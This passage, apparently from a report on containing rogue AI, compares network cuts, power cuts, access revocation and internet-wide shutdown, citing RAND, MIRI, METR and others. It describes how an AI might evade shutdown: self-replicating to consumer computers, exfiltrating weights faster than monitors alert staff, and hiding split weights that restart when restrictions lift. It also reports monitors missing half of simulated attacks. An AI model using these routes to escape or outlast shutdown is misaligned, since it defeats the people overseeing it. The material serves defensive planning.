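| Whole copies in twenty data centres | Every site keeps running, out of reach | Instances that need the broken links stop, and the others keep running |
| A small model on thousands of ordinary computers | Every computer keeps running | There is nothing to cut except the computer's own wiring |

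The ten-machine system might be LLaMA 3-70B, with eight of its 80 layers in each of ten cities and no other copy anywhere. Every token has to pass through all ten machines, so cutting off any one of them stops the model, whether at the line into the building or the cable behind the machine. Any of the ten site owners could do this without asking the others.

When the link returns, though, the machines still have their layers, and the model can carry on if the software has not quit. A lasting shutdown still only requires wiping one machine, including its disk, because no other machine has its eight layers.

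The system with twenty data centres resembles a large commercial service. Cutting all twenty off from the outside world disconnects the users, but every instance can keep running. Agents can also keep running if their control programs and tools are in the same building. A large data centre contains thousands of servers, so an agent cut off inside one may still have many machines to act on. If the cuts miss one site, it can serve users worldwide, up to its capacity.

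Cutting the network inside the data centres would stop instances that run across several servers, but not those that fit in one. An instance of DeepSeek-V3 spread over 144 GPUs would stop when its servers lost contact with each other, while an instance of Mistral Large 4 on a single server would keep running. To stop every single-server instance this way, staff would have to disconnect the GPUs inside each server from one another, and switching the servers off would be much simpler.

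For the small model, suppose that 5,000 home and office computers each hold LLaMA 2-7B, which takes 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Here the site boundary is each computer's internet connection, and each of the 5,000 connections leads to a complete model that can run without a network.

Removing the model would be difficult too. If people found and cleaned 99% of the 5,000 computers, 50 copies would remain. Sending a copy at 100 megabits per second takes less than five minutes. If each surviving copy and its successors kept making new ones at that rate, there would be 5,000 again after seven doublings, or about 33 minutes. Regrowth would take longer in practice because breaking into a new computer takes longer than sending it a file, but cleaning nearly all of the machines may still achieve little once the network is back.

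LLaMA 2-7B is a weak model from 2023 and could do little harm on its own. More capable models are usually larger, which makes them harder to hide. Even the smallest version of Mistral Large 4 needs about 256 GB of memory, and few homes have a computer with that much.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw the same contrast between data centres and ordinary computers in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. In an appendix on emergency shutdown, they call shutting down data centres technically fairly simple but doubt that anyone could shut down a system that has spread widely over personal computers. They see no technological hurdles to data-centre controls, such as kill switches for chips, but say that controls on consumer computers lack even working prototypes.

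### What a cut can achieve

Cutting the network stops a model that depends on links between sites, as in the ten-machine example. When copies of a model can run without those links, a cut can still disrupt their coordination. Copies in twenty data centres might make similar decisions without contact because they have the same weights, but they could not divide up a task or share what they had learned. METR's findings on the OpenAI agents suggest that losing this coordination can matter a great deal.

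A cut also stops the model's weights from leaving the site over the network. Without a cut, the transfer time would be the size of the weights divided by the speed of the line, assuming no other traffic.

| Weights | 100 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B at 4 bits (3.5 GB) | 4.7 minutes | 28 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits (0.53 TB) | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 42 seconds |
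| Mistral Large 4 at 16 bits (2.1 TB) | 47 hours | 4.7 hours | 2.8 minutes |

Whether someone can interrupt a transfer depends on how fast they react. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new OpenAI procedure in which automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test.

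That adds up to an hour, just short enough to interrupt the 70-minute transfer of Large 4 after about 85% of the weights had been sent. The receiver would have an incomplete model, at least until the transfer resumed. On a 100-gigabit line, the whole model would be sent before the alert went out.

An operator can gain time by permanently limiting the speed of outgoing traffic. A chatbot needs little bandwidth, because a 500-word answer is about 3 KB of text. A line of 100 megabits per second can carry about 4,000 such answers every second, but copying Large 4 over it takes 12 hours. Pictures and video need more bandwidth, so the limit would suit services that send them less well. A network limit also does not stop a person from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

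Some agents can spread without moving any weights, because they consist of a control program and some notes and use a model that another organisation runs. A copy of such an agent might take up a megabyte, which even the slow line can carry in under a tenth of a second. But the copy can do nothing without its link to the model, so cutting the network can still stop it from working after it has spread.

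### Shutting down the whole internet

If a model has spread around the world, there is no single site to isolate. In a RAND paper published in November 2025, Vermeer examines whether the United States could shut down the global internet instead. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread worldwide or is about to, and that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat. He considers only measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with global reach. This excludes local measures, such as splitting up a network or cutting the power to a data centre, though he thinks they are probably critical to any overall strategy.

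The internet has no main switch. Vermeer looks at three ways to disable it: targeting the routing system, through which networks learn where to send data; targeting the naming system, which translates website names into numerical addresses; and physical disconnection. His counts show how much spare capacity makes the internet hard to disable.

| Part of the internet | How many | What remains without it |
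|---|---|---|
| Exchange points, where networks connect to each other | more than 1,500 by one count, more than 1,000 by a narrower one | private connections between companies |
| Submarine cables | more than 600, including planned ones | satellites and connections within countries |
| Organisations that run the root servers, at the top of the naming system | 12, with nearly 2,000 server locations or duplicates | stored addresses, which keep most names working for about a day |

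To disable routing, the US government would need to control nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most of these are probably based abroad. It would also have to act quickly, and the shutdown would work only if the AI could not find other routes for its data.

Vermeer considers the domain name system an easier target, because nine of the 12 root-server organisations have their headquarters in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But programs need names less than people do, since an AI could store the numerical addresses and use them directly.

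Vermeer judges that physically disconnecting the whole network would take too long to be useful. A few internet exchange points carry a disproportionate share of the traffic. Disconnecting the busiest would slow the AI's copies and might isolate whole regions, but it would not separate all the copies from one another.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete the copies, and organise this without the internet. Meanwhile, the shutdown would disrupt finance, traffic control, public safety and the control systems of power and water companies. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should prepare joint responses and put prevention first.

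Much of this pessimism depends on the AI being clever enough to work around the damage. Most software relies on ordinary names and routes, and a less capable AI might too, so a partial shutdown might contain it. But few governments would accept such damage to stop a system of modest ability. The paper is also weak evidence against smaller cuts, because it does not evaluate them. Vermeer suggests that where authorities can identify specific targets, they might cut power to a group of data centres or a region instead of using a measure with global effects.

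Vermeer also considers programs that would find the rogue AI and delete it. These would need a network to reach the infected machines, so a shutdown could stop them as well. In one of his examples, the authorities release the programs before shutting down the internet. All of this is speculative, since nobody has built such programs and he doubts they could be both powerful enough to defeat the AI and safe enough to control.

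### Who decides, and where to cut

Premise 5 depends on people as well as cables. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise, each with 11 to 14 participants playing senior officials who advise the US president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried it out and have spread through computer systems worldwide.

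In the first week, the players favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI had. They also identified a few steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Officials can therefore order a cut at the site boundary before they know who or what attacked.

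Officials would still have to know which data centres to isolate. The players thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down the affected systems. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, and they wanted a plan written before the crisis. In one run they pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network, so officials would need separate communications they could trust.

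These results show what informed people would want in a crisis, not whether isolating a data centre would work. About two thirds of the participants were analysts from RAND and similar organisations, and the scenario's designers decided how far the agents had spread.

METR's analysis *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers how AI agents might get that far by copying themselves, obtaining money and computing power, and evading the authorities. The agents would have to rent accelerators or run their own, keep them working, and avoid discovery. Sceptics reply that the agents would live on the fringes of society, constantly hiding, and could hardly compete with companies that have far more accelerators. Blocking the agents' payments for computing power might also be easier than preventing the crimes that earned them the money.

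Others doubt that the authorities could act so easily. If someone tells a cloud company that a rogue AI is running on its servers, the staff may not know whether they have the legal right to shut it down, especially if the customer renting the servers is cooperating with the AI. An AI that earns money from ordinary freelance work may attract no attention at all. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because limiting the number of copies may be enough to contain an AI and is much easier than eliminating every copy, which removing it would require.

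Barnett and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power or handle payments could make it harder for rogue AI systems to spread by checking their customers' identities more strictly. To shut the systems down, they write, authorities would have to find the hardware, for example by tracing network addresses. The team warns that this could be very difficult or effectively impossible, particularly if many copies run on consumer hardware.

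### When the links return

How long a cut can last depends mainly on how much else it disconnects. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by severity. Class 0 measures disrupt at most one data centre. Class 1 includes splitting or shutting down networks and closing groups of data centres. Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure, such as the power supply, over wide areas.

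By these definitions, isolating one site of the ten-machine system is a Class 0 measure, and its owner could keep it isolated for months. Isolating twenty data centres is a Class 1 measure, and every business that relies on them would want them back. Even Class 1 measures may not be enough for the model on thousands of ordinary computers. Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated AI could spread to consumer devices that Class 1 measures do not easily reach. Class 2 measures would affect the food, water and medical care of possibly billions of people, so he would reserve them for cases where humanity is about to lose control altogether.

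He considers leaving the network off for good, or replacing the network and computing equipment before restoring service. Either would make it nearly certain that the AI was gone, but he thinks people are unlikely to do this unless the damage is already close to threatening human survival. After months of silence, people would be tempted to reconnect the old equipment, even though an AI that was only contained might also be silent.

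Gruetzemacher gives an example of how an AI might come back. Before the cut, it splits its weights and hides them on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that the authorities are lifting the restrictions, it starts the model across those devices. He concedes that such a model would need a lot of computing power and would be very slow.

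In this scenario the cut leaves only useless parts, so the four-premise inference holds while the cut lasts. But premise 7 fails, because the parts become a model again when the links return.

Splitting the model also helps the people cleaning the devices. Suppose the AI has divided its weights into 1,000 pieces and stored three copies of each, all on different devices. If people clean half of the devices, chosen at random, the chance that every piece survives somewhere is (7/8)^1000 by the formula for scattered copies, or about one in 10^58. Cleaning half of the 5,000 computers that each hold a small complete model leaves 2,500 working copies. Storing more copies of each piece would make the divided model more likely to survive, but it would also give investigators more devices to find.

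An AI could come back after a shutdown without having planned to. When an operator restores power and network connections after an incident, software may restart the same model automatically, as it would after any other fault. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests that data centres start up in a "safe mode" after an incident and stay in it until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

### Automatic shutdown

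A person who has to find the right cable may be too slow. Gruetzemacher compares automatic measures to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. Such measures suit accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. Cutting the connection stops these reactions, and operators can reconnect the systems once they have removed the cause. He adds that such a breaker should disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails.

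He prefers a planned series of increasingly severe measures against an AI that tries to keep running. Each measure stays in force until someone has verified that it worked, because the AI would only have to wait for an automatic reset.

Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", so that shutdowns would no longer have to wait for staff. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the company made that judgment after studying the incident, and the next one may look different.

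Anthropic has published worse figures for its own monitoring, in a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. Axios reports that researchers tested the monitors on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. An automatic switch can act only on what its monitor detects, so with these monitors it would have missed half of the attacks, no matter how fast it was. Anthropic has since changed its models and monitors, and it designed the attacks specially for the test, so the figures may not describe its present system.

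Legal authority is a separate problem. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill pending in the US House of Representatives, would allow federal officials to require companies to disable models the officials judge capable of causing catastrophic harm. The bill could settle who decides in the case of the twenty data centres, but it would do little about copies that no company controls.

### Links, power and access

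Cutting links is one of several ways to interrupt an AI system, and they work on different parts of it.

| Measure | Complete instances on the site | Weights on disk | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting links | keep running | survive | everyone else who uses those links loses them |
| Cutting power | stop | survive | everything on the same supply stops |
| Revoking access | keep running, but lose users or tools | survive | few, if the system that checks access still works |

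Cutting power shuts down the complete copies that a network cut leaves running, so it is the stronger measure against a model in twenty data centres. It also erases the accelerators' memory, including any record of what the model was doing, which a network cut would preserve. Data centres have batteries and generators, so cutting the public supply may not stop anything at first, and someone may have to switch off the equipment on site. Switching off thousands of laptops, each with its own battery, would mean visiting every one. Barnett and colleagues mention shutting down parts of the electrical grid as a subject for further research, but say it is unclear whether this or any other measure could stop such a system.

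Revoking access, as MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch" does, can stop one agent without disrupting thousands of customers. This works for an agent that runs elsewhere and calls a commercial model, because the company that runs the model can refuse the agent's requests without knowing where it is. It does not help against a copy of the model on a machine that the AI or its accomplices control.

Companies can combine these measures. Since the July incident, OpenAI has been building more isolated sandboxes, restricting their internet access and tightening control over the weights. In an emergency, it is better to tell a data centre's servers to stop before cutting its links, unless the weights are already being sent out. Once the links are cut, the command can no longer reach the servers, and someone has to travel there. A separate control network that the AI cannot use would let the operator cut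 the links immediately and still send the command.

Under a 2024 proposal, cutting a data centre off from the network would eventually shut down its AI chips. Axios describes a design by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that work only with a valid operating licence. If each licence lasted a week and chips had to fetch the next one over the network, those in an isolated data centre would keep running the model until their licences expired, and then stop. No one would need to enter the building, and even complete copies of the weights would be useless on those chips.

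Such chips would also stop after an accidental cut. A hospital that ran a model on its own servers would lose it after a week without a connection, so the length of the licence would be a compromise between safety and reliability. The design would need protection against forged licences, and countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to require the design in all such chips. It would not affect chips already in use or the home computers in the third example. According to Axios, the think tank says versions of the technology exist but need to be made harder to bypass. Barnett and colleagues, however, gave hardware controls of this general kind their lowest rating for readiness in 2025.
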